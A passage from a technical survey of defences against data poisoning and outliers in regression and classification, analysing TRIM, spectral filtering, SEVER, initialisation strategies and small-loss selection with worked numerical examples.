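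These results are good evidence that TRIM works against attackers who don't anticipate trimming. But the attacks targeted ordinary regression, not TRIM, and TRIM was given the number of planted examples. The planted features also had to stay within the range of the real ones, which excludes outliers like the units error above. The accuracy guarantee covers only the global minimum of the trimmed loss, which the algorithm may not find. With α planted examples per clean one, the guarantee bounds the error on some fraction 1 − α of the clean samples by 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's loss, but doesn't bound the error on the rest.

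*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with assumed outlier fractions from 0 to 10%. Test error rose both when the fraction was too low, because planted examples stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean samples.

Many defences are built on the idea that poisoned data is deliberately dissimilar to clean data, as *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) points out. But an attacker can craft poisoned data that is not dissimilar in whatever quantity the defence measures. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) cites *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) for the finding that correlated outliers often have lower loss than real data under the learned model. The experiments in *Sever* confirm this.

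### Ordinary distance, unusual direction

In high dimensions, outliers can have ordinary losses even at w*. Suppose each example is a point in 500 dimensions, the loss is the squared distance from w, and the clean samples are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Their squared distances from the clean mean average 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. An adversary controls 10% of a large dataset and puts all its outliers at one point whose squared distance from the clean mean is also 500.

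No ranking by loss can identify these outliers, because their loss at w* is average. If trimming starts at the mean of all the data, the outliers' squared distance from it is 405, which is already below that of nearly every clean sample. A better starting point would not help, because even if trimming starts at w*, discarding the worst-fitting 10% removes only clean samples, and the refit moves 2.5 units towards the outliers.

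The outliers are conspicuous in one direction. Along the line from the clean mean to the outliers, the clean samples have a variance of 1, while the whole dataset has a variance of about 46. In general, if a share ε of the data lies a distance D from the clean mean, it shifts the overall mean by δ = εD and adds

ε(1 − ε)D² = (1 − ε)δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.1, moving the mean by 1 therefore adds 9 to the variance. Outliers that scatter around their common centre add even more. If no direction has a large variance, the outliers cannot have moved the mean far.

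### Choosing the weights

This suggests giving example i a weight qᵢ and choosing the weights to minimise

V(q) = max over unit vectors v of Σ qᵢ(v·(xᵢ − μ_q))²,

where μ_q = Σ qᵢxᵢ is the weighted mean. V(q) is the largest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix, and the maximising v is its top eigenvector. The weights must add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n). The cap means that they can remove at most a share ε of the data. Without it, putting all the weight on one example would reduce the variance to zero.

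Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, analyse a simple reweighting method known as filtering. One step works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted mean μ_q and the top eigenvector v.
2. Give each example the score gᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − μ_q))².
3. Multiply each weight by 1 − gᵢ/g_max, where g_max is the largest score, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

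The method stops once V(q) falls below a threshold based on the clean variance. In the 500-dimensional example, the outliers have a score of 405 and the clean samples have an average score of 6. Starting from equal weights, one step removes every outlier and reduces the average clean weight by only 1.5% before rescaling. Apart from sampling error, the mean's error along that direction falls from 2.24 to about 0.01.

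The objective V is not convex, because μ_q depends on the weights. In one dimension, V(q) is the ordinary weighted variance, which equals the minimum of Σ qᵢ(xᵢ − c)² over all centres c. For a fixed c, the best weights keep the examples nearest to c, so minimising V in one dimension is the same as minimising the trimmed squared loss. The two objectives differ in higher dimensions, because squared distance adds up all the directions, while V measures only the direction with the largest variance.

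### Why stationary points suffice

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) proves that when ε is small, every stationary point of this objective gives an estimate with error of order ε√log(1/ε), in any number of dimensions. The result assumes that the clean samples are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, that n is at least of order d/ε² in d dimensions, up to logarithms, and that the weights may remove up to a fraction 2ε of the samples.

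The proof shows that a point with large error cannot be stationary. If μ_q is a distance r from the true mean, with r well above the claimed error, then V is large. The clean samples cannot produce that much variance, so some outlier with positive weight must lie at least of order r/ε away along v. Because the weights may remove 2ε, at least 2εn examples have weights below the cap. At most εn of these are outliers, so at least εn are clean, and one of the clean ones must lie close to the true mean along v. Moving weight from the outlier to this clean sample reduces the objective, so the point is not stationary.

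Gradient descent reaches stationary points only approximately, and V has kinks where two directions tie for the largest variance. Cheng and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to points where a smoothed version of V has a small gradient. They prove that projected gradient descent can start from any weights and find such a point within on the order of n²d⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples in 10 dimensions, that is 10¹² steps, so the result mainly explains why the problem is tractable. Using a smoother version of the objective reduces the bound to order nd³/ε.

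### The threshold of one third

Zhu and colleagues found exactly how many outliers this landscape tolerates. They assume only that the clean samples have variance at most σ² in every direction. If ε is below 1/3, every stationary point satisfies

V(q) ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε))²·σ².

| ε | Largest possible V(q)/σ² | Bound on the error of the mean, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.81 |
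| 0.2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 6.9 |
| 1/3 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

The argument combines two inequalities. Let s² = V(q), and let δ be the distance between μ_q and the clean mean. The derivative of V with respect to qᵢ is the score gᵢ, apart from a constant that is the same for every example. At a stationary point, no other permitted weights can therefore have a lower average score. Equal weights on the clean samples are permitted, and their average score is the clean variance along v plus the squared distance between the two means along v. This gives

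s² ≤ σ² + δ².

The second inequality is δ ≤ (s + σ)√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which holds because both sets of weights remove at most a fraction ε of the same dataset and so overlap heavily. Substituting it into the first gives s² − σ² ≤ (s + σ)²·ε/(1 − 2ε). Dividing by s + σ and rearranging gives (1 − 3ε)s ≤ (1 − ε)σ, which is the theorem.

Three points on a line give a counterexample at ε = 1/3: clean samples at 0 and 1, and an outlier at 100. If the sample at 0 has weight 0 and the other two have weight 1/2 each, the mean is 50.5. The sample at 0 then has the largest squared distance from the mean, 2,550 compared with 2,450 for the other two. Giving it a small weight would increase the variance, so this is a local minimum, however far out the outlier is.

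With fewer outliers, the weights must keep more clean samples, which limit how far the outliers can shift the mean. If the three points are replaced by a share ε at −1, a share 1 − 2ε at 0 and a share ε of outliers at b, removing the samples at −1 is stationary only if b is at most (1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε). This bound is 7 for ε = 0.3 and about 1.3 for ε = 0.1. An outlier beyond the bound has a higher score than the removed samples, so weight moves from it to them.

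### Reaching one half from equal weights

The counterexample works only if the initial weights are bad. If they are equal, the mean of 0, 1 and 100 is 33.7, and the outlier has by far the highest score. One filtering step then removes it and leaves a mean of 0.505.

Zhu and colleagues prove that filtering from equal weights works for every ε below 1/2, the highest breakdown point possible for this problem. As long as V(q) is above the stopping threshold, the outliers account for at least half of the weighted total score, so each step takes at least as much weight from them as from the clean samples. The outliers start with a share ε of the weight, so the clean samples lose at most ε. Each step removes at least one example completely, which limits the number of steps to order εn.

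The final V(q) is at most 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² times σ². This factor is 2.8 at ε = 0.1, 8.8 at 0.3 and 30 at 0.4. The bound is worse than the one for stationary points when ε is small, but it is still finite beyond one third. The proof requires equal starting weights, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a badly started filter can fail at outlier fractions much smaller than one third. A second version takes smaller steps and restores the caps after each one. It works from any starting weights, but only for ε below about 1/3.

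### A convex problem behind the non-convex one

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, explain the threshold differently. If someone knew the true mean μ, they could measure the spread around μ instead of μ_q. Let H(q) be the largest amount, over all directions, by which this spread exceeds the true variance. For fixed μ, the spread in each direction is linear in the weights, so H is a maximum of linear functions, which makes it convex and rules out bad local minima. H can't be computed because μ is unknown, but the gradient of the observable objective approximates the gradient of H.

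They prove that H grows at least quadratically as the weighted mean moves away. Let β be the share of the data that the weights may remove, which should slightly exceed ε, and let q° minimise H. When the distance between the means is more than r,

H(q) ≥ H(q°) + ((1 − β)/β)·(‖μ_q − μ_q°‖ − r)²,

where r is of the order of the best achievable error. The growth factor (1 − β)/β is the same as in the earlier calculation of how much variance a shift of the mean adds. Using the observable gradient instead of the true one introduces an error of up to about twice the squared distance between the means. Each step therefore makes progress if (1 − β)/β is above 2, which means β below 1/3. Someone who allows the weights to remove 1.5 times the actual outlier fraction is therefore covered only up to ε = 2/9.

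The analysis covers four algorithms, each of which computes one top eigenvector per step:

- Hedge, which multiplies each weight by an exponential function of its score.
- The projected subgradient method, which subtracts a multiple of the score.
- A multiplicative update similar to filtering, with smaller steps and with the caps restored each time.
- A new method that measures the size of a step by how far it moves the weighted mean.

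For the first three, the error due to stopping after T steps shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The new method achieves a rate of T^(−1/2), so four times as many are enough. However, it has to solve a quadratic optimisation problem at each step and requires the clean variance to be known.

All four algorithms showed the one-third threshold in numerical experiments. Zhu and colleagues had expected a better analysis to extend their capped method to one half when it starts from equal weights. The four algorithms also start from equal weights, so the experiments are some evidence against that expectation, but not proof.

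The methods adapt to how heavy the clean data's tails are without being given this information. If the clean distribution has p finite moments and the same variance in every direction, the outliers' contribution to the error is of order ε^(1−1/p), which is √ε for p = 2 and close to ε for large p. If the variances differ between directions in an unknown way, the error is generally of order √ε, however light or heavy the tails are.

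### Regression and quasi-gradients

Regression needs a different measure of spread, because large features are harmless if the labels agree with them. Zhu and colleagues use two conditions. The first limits the fourth-moment ratio

K(q) = max over v of Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)⁴ / (Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)²)²,

which is 3 for Gaussian features and very large when a few examples dominate. In the example with the error of units, K is 1 for the clean samples and about 101 for the full dataset.

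Minimising K directly can fail with a single outlier. Suppose 499 clean samples have a feature of 0, 500 have a feature of 1, and one outlier has a feature of 100. The weights may remove one example. Removing the outlier gives K = 2, while removing one of the zeros gives K = 906. Yet the second choice is stationary. When one example dominates both sums, K is roughly 1 divided by its weight, so reducing that weight slightly makes K larger. On the way to removing the outlier, K would have to rise to about 5,000 before it fell to 2. With more clean samples and a more distant outlier, ε can be as small and K as large as one likes. (The published proof removes samples with non-zero features instead of zeros, and its point is not stationary because one derivative has the wrong sign. Removing zeros repairs it.)

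The solution is to score each example by the numerator alone, (v·xᵢ)⁴, instead of using K. Zhu and colleagues' derivative. The outlier then scores 100 million and no clean sample scores above 1, so one filtering step removes the outlier.

They call such a score a generalised quasi-gradient. By definition, if the average score under q is no higher than under some other permitted weights p, then the objective at q is at most C times the objective at p, for some constant C. Standard methods for repeated decisions keep reducing the weights of high-scoring examples, and over many steps their average score is nearly as low as that of any fixed set of weights. This includes equal weights on the clean samples, even though the method isn't told which samples are clean. So at some step the condition holds, at least approximately, with these equal weights as p, and the objective is then at most a constant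 times its value at p. For K, the constant is 4 when ε is small enough.

The second condition, on labels, uses the residual rᵢ of example i at the least-squares fit with the current weights qᵢ. The method limits Σ qᵢrᵢ²(v·xᵢ)² relative to Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)² in every direction v, and scores each example by rᵢ²(v·xᵢ)². A point can pass this test with large features if its residual is small, or with a large residual if its features are small.

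Together, the two filters give a fit whose excess squared error is of order ε, compared with √ε for the best earlier efficient method under similar assumptions. The guarantee requires ε to be below 1/(200κ³), where κ² is the value of K on the clean data. For Gaussian features, this limit is about 0.001. Maximising K over all directions is computationally hard in general, so the efficient version solves a relaxed problem and requires a stronger assumption about the clean features.

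### SEVER: filtering the gradients

SEVER, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, applies the same idea to any model that training can fit by minimising an average loss. It treats the examples' gradients as the data points whose mean the outliers have shifted. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the remaining examples in the usual way.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient.
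3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the squared component of its centred gradient along v, remove some of the highest-scoring examples, and refit.

At a fit, the gradients of the remaining samples add up to zero. So if outliers have moved the fit away from w*, their gradients must cancel the total gradient of the clean samples, however small the outliers' losses are. In the units-error example, with the loss ½(y − xw)², each clean sample has a gradient of about −1 at the fitted line, and the outlier has a gradient of about 100. The outlier has the smallest loss but accounts for 99% of the total score. For linear regression, the score is the same rᵢ²(v·xᵢ)² that Zhu and colleagues use.

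A single large gradient would also be easy to find by its length. Direction matters when there are many outliers and many parameters, for the same reason as in the 500-dimensional example. Clean gradients with standard deviation σ in each of d directions typically have length σ√d, so if a clipping threshold leaves them intact, outliers can shift the average gradient by about εσ√d. SEVER's error bound does not depend on d. If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction at every w, and their average is close to the true expected gradient, SEVER finds a point where the true gradient is at most of order σ√ε, provided each fit reaches an almost stationary point. This holds for non-convex losses too, although the point may not be a good minimum. For linear regression, the parameter error is of order √ε, but the theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples.

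Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with filters that use the same rounds but score samples by loss, gradient length or the distance of their features from the mean. For regression, they planted nearly identical outliers that cancel the correlation between features and labels, so the fitted model predicts zero everywhere. The outliers' losses fell well within the range of the clean samples' losses. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly clean samples. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% outliers, the test error was 1.42 with SEVER and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on uncorrupted data.

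The difference was larger in classification. On synthetic data with 1.5% outliers, filtering by loss left a test error above 30%, while SEVER came close to the 5.8% achieved on clean data. On a spam dataset with 1% outliers, SEVER's error was at most 7.3% across 96 versions of the attack, while the other methods' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. This is strong evidence that gradient direction can reveal outliers that filtering by loss misses. The experiments included the attack settings that harmed SEVER most, but not attacks designed from scratch against it. The number of examples to remove was based on the true outlier fraction.

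SEVER can miss outliers that have no current influence on the model. With 3% outliers in the spam data, two rounds of filtering left an error of 13.5% under the worst attack. The model classified some of the outliers correctly, and their hinge loss and gradient were zero. After SEVER removed the others, the refitted model misclassified some of these outliers, which made them detectable. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks that had caused the problem.

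Ranking n examples by loss in a linear model with d features takes one pass over the n × d data matrix and a sort, and a min-k step evaluates only k losses. To find v, SEVER must multiply repeatedly by the n × d matrix of gradients. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the number of passes for this kind of calculation is of order log(d) divided by the permitted relative error, or roughly 60 for 500 features and an error of 10%. Estimating the gradient robustly throughout training would require these passes at every step. SEVER makes them only after a complete fit, and two to four rounds were enough in the experiments, so much of the extra time goes into refitting. Memory is a bigger obstacle for large models. With 50,000 examples and 10 million parameters, the gradient matrix has 500 billion entries and takes up two terabytes at 32-bit precision.

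## Where training starts and how it can leave a bad minimum

Filtering by spread tolerates more outliers when it starts from equal weights. The starting point also matters for methods that favour small losses, but only if their objective has more than one basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which a method ends at a given minimum). With a cluster of 20% outliers and equal curvatures, the min-k rule with k = 3 ends near w* from any starting point, so a better start would only save time. With k = 4 there is a second basin, and the starting point determines which minimum the rule reaches. A better start does not change the basins, but changing the objective during training can remove the bad one for a while, and noisy steps can sometimes carry w out of it.

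### Starting from the ordinary fit

The remedy that takes the least computation is to run plain SGD on all the data before starting to select by loss. In the two-centre example with equal curvatures, the ordinary fit is at w = ε and the ridge is at 1/2, so the ordinary fit is in the good basin for every k as long as outliers are a minority. With 30% outliers and k = 10, a run from the outliers' centre ends at 0.972, while a run from the ordinary fit ends at 0.000006. For neural networks, the equivalent is to train briefly on all the data and begin selecting before the network has memorised the outliers.

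Steep outliers can put the ordinary fit in the wrong basin. If each clean loss is aw² and each outlier loss is b(w − 1)², the ordinary fit satisfies w/(1 − w) = (ε/(1 − ε))·(b/a), and the ridge is where w/(1 − w) = √(b/a). The fit is on the outliers' side once

ε > 1 / (1 + √(b/a)).

If the outliers' features are ten times larger than the clean ones, the ordinary fit stops being a safe start above 9.1% outliers. With k = 2, a bad minimum already exists above 4.7%, so between these two fractions the ordinary fit is a safe start even though a random one is not. With 15% outliers and k = 5, the min-k rule moves from the ordinary fit at 0.946 to 0.992. From w = 0, it would have ended at 0.0075.

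A single distant outlier can cause the same problem, even if the min-k rule would ignore it. In the earlier example with 900 clean samples at 0, 99 outliers at 1 and one at 1,000, the ordinary fit is close to the cluster of outliers at 1. This does no harm with k = 2 because there is only one minimum, but with k = 7 the cluster has its own minimum at 0.52, and a run from the ordinary fit ends there. Starting from the median, which is 0, avoids this.

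### Starting where the clean samples rank first

A stronger condition on the starting point is that every clean loss is below every outlier loss. Corollary 1 of Shah and colleagues, the earlier comparison of the min-k rule with SGD for k = 2 and a clean share of at most half, relies on it. Under the corollary's conditions, one step of either method multiplies the squared distance to w* by at most

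1 − 2ηλ(1 − ηL)(1 − ε),

plus a remainder that is no larger for the min-k rule. Here λ is the strong convexity of the average clean loss and L is the largest curvature.

The noise condition is very strict. For small steps, the length of every clean gradient at w* must be at most about λ/(2n) times the current distance to w*. With 1,000 examples and λ = 1, this limit is about 0.0005 times the distance.

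The corollary also needs two assumptions about the outliers. Its proof assumes that every outlier is less likely to be selected than under SGD. This is false for outliers in the better-ranked half, and some outliers must rank there whenever they are a clear majority. The proof also assumes that the outliers pull w away from w*, which can be false even when all the clean samples rank first. For example, if 40% of the samples are clean and lie at 0, the other 60% are outliers at 1, and w starts at −0.5, then the outliers pull w towards w* = 0. SGD's average step towards w* is 2.2η, while the min-k rule's is 1.72η.

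The conclusion holds in this example when training starts between the clean centre and the ridge. The min-k rule ends at 0.36 and SGD at 0.6, so a good start lets the min-k rule do better even when most samples are outliers. But an advantage at each step does not guarantee a better result. With 75% outliers, the left candidate, ε² = 0.5625, lies beyond the ridge and is not a minimum. A min-k run from w = 0 satisfies the ranking condition at first, but it drifts across the ridge, no longer satisfies the condition, and ends at 0.94, whereas SGD ends at 0.75.

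The condition that every clean sample ranks first is also much stricter than necessary. In the earlier regression with Gaussian features, an outlier with a tiny feature has a tiny loss at any w. With 1,000 samples and 30% outliers, w would have to be within roughly 0.001 of w* for all the clean samples to rank first. Yet the min-k rule with k = 2 reaches its only minimum, near 0.055, from anywhere between 0 and 1. The condition does not hold even at that minimum.

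### Many random starts

If no single start is trustworthy, one can try many and keep the best result. A common method fits the model to a random subset of m examples, with m just large enough to determine the parameters. In a large dataset, such a subset is entirely clean with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. To draw at least one clean subset with probability P, the number of subsets must be at least

log(1 − P) / log(1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ).

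For ε = 0.3 and m = 5, each subset is clean with probability 0.168. Seventeen subsets are enough for P = 95%, and 26 for P = 99%. The number grows exponentially with m:

| Subset size m | Subsets for P = 99%, ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 26 | 146 |
| 20 | 36 | 5,770 | 4.8 million |
| 50 | 892 | 260 million | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

Fast-LTS, an algorithm by Peter Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen for least trimmed squares, saves time by screening its starting points. In its standard form, it draws 500 subsets, applies two rounds of keeping and refitting to each, and continues only from the ten fits with the smallest trimmed loss. With 30% outliers, 500 subsets are ample for five parameters, but for 20 parameters there is only a 33% chance that at least one subset is free of outliers.

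RANSAC also fits small random subsets of the measurements, and it scores each fit by how many other measurements agree with it. Talak and colleagues describe it as the usual choice for low-dimensional problems in computer vision. It is fast when the subsets are small and outliers are fairly rare, but it does not guarantee a globally optimal fit.

A clean subset is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good start. Noise can make a fit to five clean points very inaccurate, which is one reason for the refitting rounds. A subset with outliers can still work, because the start only has to be in the right basin. In the two-centre example with ε = 0.3, the mean of five random examples is on the clean side of 1/2 whenever at most two of them are outliers, which happens 84% of the time. Three starts are therefore enough for P = 99%.

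Someone who uses restarts must also be able to recognise the best result. In the two-centre example, the surrogate's value at a minimum is P(1 − P), where P is now the outlier probability at that minimum. With ε = 0.3 and k = 3, this is 0.026 at the good minimum and 0.225 at the bad one. With equal curvatures, the good minimum is lower whenever outliers are a minority. If outliers are the majority, the bad minimum is lower, so choosing the lowest value selects the wrong one, and more restarts only make the search more likely to find it.

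### A robust first estimate

A less accurate method with no bad minima provides a more reliable start. Two-stage methods for bounded losses start from a convex fit, such as the Huber or least absolute deviations fit, and then descend on the bounded loss. Hammouda and colleagues' algorithm takes steps on the sum of absolute errors only until the median absolute error falls below a threshold, and then switches to the Welsch loss. If outliers are a minority, no fit can pass this test by fitting only them. For corrupted features, Hammouda and colleagues recommend filtering the data first, since a leverage point can ruin the least absolute deviations fit.

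Some problems have no convex objective to start from. In phase retrieval, with measurements yᵢ = (xᵢ·w*)², the squared loss is non-convex even on clean data. The usual start comes from the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

For Gaussian xᵢ and a w* of length 1, the expectation of M is I + 2w*w*ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Its top eigenvector therefore points along w*. But one huge yᵢ can turn M's top eigenvector towards xᵢ. Huishuai Zhang, Yuejie Chi and Yingbin Liang addressed this in 2016 with a method that discards measurements far above the median when it builds M, and discards unusually large errors in the later gradient steps.

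Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, extend the two-stage approach to labels of the form y = f(x·w*) + noise, where the features are Gaussian and f is known. An adversary may change a share ε of both features and labels. They write that efficient phase retrieval under this kind of contamination was first achieved in 2025, initially for labels without noise. Their own conditions cover many other functions, including GELU and Swish, which are common in neural networks and are not monotonic.

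The first condition guarantees a ball around w* in which the expected squared loss is convex. Let μ be the smallest curvature at w*, and let M₁ and M₂ bound the typical sizes of f′ and f″ within distance R (as fourth-moment averages). A ball of radius R is convex if

6√15·M₁M₂·R ≤ μ,

because the curvature then cannot fall to zero before w reaches the edge of the ball. All these quantities come from one-dimensional averages, so R does not shrink as the number of features grows.

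The guaranteed radius R can still be small. For phase retrieval, μ is 4 and the condition gives R ≈ 0.03. Calculating the curvature directly shows that the loss is convex out to a distance of about 0.38, so the guarantee understates the basin's radius by a factor of more than ten.

The second condition ensures that a matrix similar to M has w* as its top eigenvector. A robust eigenvector method then gives a starting point with an error of order ε^(1/4). Das and colleagues describe this as the lower limit on the spectral stage's error. The exponent is plausible because the variance along a direction falls with the square of its angle from the direction of greatest variance. If contamination can hide a difference in variance of order √ε, it can hide an angle of order ε^(1/4).

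From this start, gradient descent with robustly estimated gradients reduces the error to order σ√ε, where σ² is the noise variance. The running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, ε^(1/4) is 0.32 and √ε is 0.1.

The theorem allows a constant fraction of outliers, but that constant may be tiny. If the spectral error were exactly ε^(1/4), the starting point for phase retrieval would be inside the guaranteed ball only for ε below about one in a million, and inside the actual basin only for ε below about 2%. The result is therefore better evidence that the two stages work together in any dimension than that they tolerate many outliers.

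### Changing the objective during training

Graduated non-convexity first minimizes a convex or nearly convex objective, then makes the objective more selective in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. In the earlier example of nine values near 0 and one at 100, lowering the scale s of the Welsch loss moves the only minimum from 10 to 0.06 before a second minimum appears near the outlier. Gradually raising k from 1 has a similar effect on the min-k rule. With equal curvatures and a minority of outliers, the good minimum moves from ε to εᵏ without crossing the ridge.

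According to Talak and colleagues, a popular 2020 version of this approach has no convergence guarantee. Work from 2023 proved that two newer versions converge to approximate stationary points of the robust objective, but these points need not be near w*.

The method fails if the path starts on the wrong side and the bad minimum exists at every scale. In the earlier example with the units error, the ordinary fit is at 0.0011, far from w* = 1, and the bad record has the smallest loss there. Lowering s, however slowly, reduces the weights of the clean samples first, so w moves to 0.001 and fits the bad record exactly.

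The adaptive alternation algorithm of Talak and colleagues resets the cut-off so that the average weight equals the expected clean share. In the ten-value example, a version with Welsch weights, a full refit in each round and the correct clean share of 0.9 moves the estimate from 10 to 2.06, 0.18 and then 0.007. Even from a start at 100, exactly on the outlier, one refit moves the estimate to 11.1, because the cut-off has to be wide enough to give the clean samples substantial weight.

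The two-centre example shows how far this can go. Let u be the weight of each clean sample and t that of each outlier. The reset requires (1 − ε)u + εt = 1 − ε, and the refit gives w = εt/(1 − ε), so u = 1 − w at any point where the algorithm stops. Welsch weights also satisfy t = u^(((1 − w)/w)²). A stopping point away from 0 therefore requires

w = (ε/(1 − ε))·(1 − w)^(((1 − w)/w)²).

Numerically, this has no solution between 0 and 1 when ε is below about 0.466, so the algorithm reaches w* from any start. Trimming with the same known share has a bad fixed point once ε exceeds 1/3. The smooth weights do better because they never completely discard the clean samples.

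This advantage depends on equal curvatures and on knowing the clean share. In the units example, the algorithm stays near 0.0011. In the ten-value example, if the user sets the share to 0.95 instead of 0.9, the outlier must keep a weight of at least 0.5, and w cannot fall below 5.3.

Talak and colleagues prove a more general result about the region in which the algorithm converges. For SGD, the region consists of all w at which the outliers' mean squared effect on the gradients is below a limit. Their algorithm multiplies each outlier's squared effect by the square of its weight, which makes the region larger. But the theorem assumes that every iterate stays inside the region, so it does not identify a basin of attraction. Near a bad minimum that a run needs to escape, the outliers' weights are close to 1, so reweighting enlarges the region very little. Talak and colleagues also say they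 found it hard to relate convergence to the outlier fraction.

Their scene-reconstruction experiment gives some direct evidence about the landscape. They trained one model with their algorithm and another with Adam, a common variant of SGD, and plotted the training loss along the line between the two solutions. The solutions were at different minima. The loss around the Adam solution changed with the outlier fraction, while the loss around their algorithm's solution hardly changed. Because the corruption was random, this is evidence only about escaping minima caused by scattered outliers, and the experiment didn't test outliers that form a competing pattern.

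### Noise in the steps

SGD's noise can also carry w out of a minimum. Write one step as w − η(∇F(w) + z), where z is random noise with mean zero, and let v = w − η∇F(w) be the point that the step would have reached without noise. If the noise has the same distribution at every step, the next such point is on average

v − η∇E[F(v − ηz)],

where the expectation is over z. So v follows gradient descent on a version of F that averages each value with those nearby, over a distance of about η times the size of the noise. Robert Kleinberg, Yuanzhi Li and Yang Yuan used this argument in 2018 to show that SGD can pass through local minima if the averaged function slopes towards the solution.

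For the nine clean values with k = 2 and η = 0.1, the noise moves w by about 0.04 per step. Averaging the loss over that distance largely removes the ridges between the four minima.

A cluster of outliers creates a much wider basin. With ε = 0.2 and k = 10, the bad minimum is at 0.893, and the rule selects a clean sample in only 10.7% of steps. At η = 0.05, each clean step multiplies w by 0.9, so the quickest escape takes six clean steps in a row. The probability that the next six steps are all clean is 1.5 in a million. At η = 0.01, the quickest escape takes 29 clean steps in a row, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁸. Less direct routes make the total probability of escape higher than these figures, but escape still quickly becomes rare as the steps get smaller.

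Escape is even rarer when more outliers agree. With ε = 0.3 and η = 0.05, the quickest escape takes seven clean steps in a row and has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. The ridge remains at 1/2, but clean steps are less frequent and the minimum is farther from the ridge. Larger steps would help early in training, and a run that crosses the ridge is very unlikely to return because, on the other side, the rule almost never selects outliers. But most practical training averages several selected examples per step, which reduces the noise and makes crossing harder.

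### A deliberately bad start

In *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether their method could recover from a start that favoured outliers. The method chooses a small training subset by learning a sampling probability for each example. They took 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and mislabelled 1,000 of them by adding 2 to the digit, wrapping around after 9 so that 9 became 1. They then gave 200 of the mislabelled images 90% of the sampling probability and spread the other 10% over the remaining 9,800 images. A sample of 200 draws would initially contain about 180 wrong labels.

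Within 50 rounds, the probability had moved to correctly labelled images. The highest-probability subsets were almost entirely clean at every size tested, from 50 to 250 images. A similar test on CIFAR-10 also showed strong recovery.

The method had substantial help, however. Before the test, Cai and colleagues trained a reference model on a separate set of 10,000 correctly labelled images and kept it fixed. In each round, the method trains a model on the current sample and raises an example's probability according to

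(loss under the current model) − (loss under the reference model).

At the start, the current model has learned mostly wrong labels, so correctly labelled images have large losses under it and small losses under the reference model. Both terms therefore favour the correctly labelled images. After the current model recovers, the mislabelled images have the large losses under it, and the first term alone would favour them. The second term prevents this because their losses are also large under the reference model.

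Cai and colleagues report no run without the clean set, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the clean set and how much from the update rule. The clean set was as large as the contaminated pool, and its model could have identified most of the wrong labels directly. The test is good evidence that a trusted reference can overcome a very bad start, but not that small-loss selection could recover without one. A rule that favours small current losses would have favoured the mislabelled images at the same starting point.

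## Neural networks: small-loss selection and memorised outliers

In the two-centre example, no value of w fits both groups, so a method has to end near one of them. But a large neural network has enough parameters to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Once it does, the outliers' losses are as small as those of the clean samples.

### A minimum that fits every example

If a network has memorised the whole training set, every individual loss is zero, and so is every weighted sum of losses. The network is a global minimum of the average loss, the min-k surrogate, the trimmed loss and every bounded loss. It is also a clean optimum, because it minimises the average loss over the clean samples. A network that fits only the clean samples has the same trimmed loss, if trimming discards enough examples. Its min-k surrogate is higher, because the rule still selects an outlier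 with probability εᵏ. The two networks differ in their accuracy on new data, which none of these objectives measures.

Wrong labels can reduce the weight a linear model gives to the true class, even when the model has enough parameters to memorise them. Suppose 1,000 images belong to two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and 200 of them have the wrong label. Each image has a feature equal to its true class and a private feature that no other image shares. The prediction for an image is u times its class feature plus a separate parameter for its private feature. The model has 1,001 parameters, so it can fit every label by adjusting the private ones. Gradient descent from zero ends with no training error and u = 0.599. If the 200 mislabelled images are removed first, it ends with u = 0.999.

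Reducing the weight of the wrong labels does not have the same effect as removing them. Even if each wrong label has a thousandth of the weight of a correct one, u still ends at 0.599. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that such reweighting does not change where training ends for any linear model with more parameters than examples, squared loss and linearly independent feature vectors. Whatever the weights are, each step adds a combination of the examples' feature vectors to w. Only one point that training can reach this way fits all the labels, so every method that drives the training loss to zero ends there. The weights may change during training, but the proof that the loss goes to zero requires each one to settle at a positive value. Under the same assumptions, the difference between the predictions of very wide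 networks trained with and without reweighting vanishes as the width grows.

The min-k rule with replacement has the same problem, because it gives every example a positive probability. Since some parameters now fit every example, including the outliers, the earlier argument for data on which every example agrees applies. In the linear model, the only reachable point where the average step is zero is the one where plain SGD also ends. The rule therefore only delays memorisation, though the delay can be long. While the clean samples have lower losses than the outliers, the rule selects the average outlier εᵏ⁻¹ times as often as SGD does, or 1/625 as often for ε = 0.2 and k = 5.

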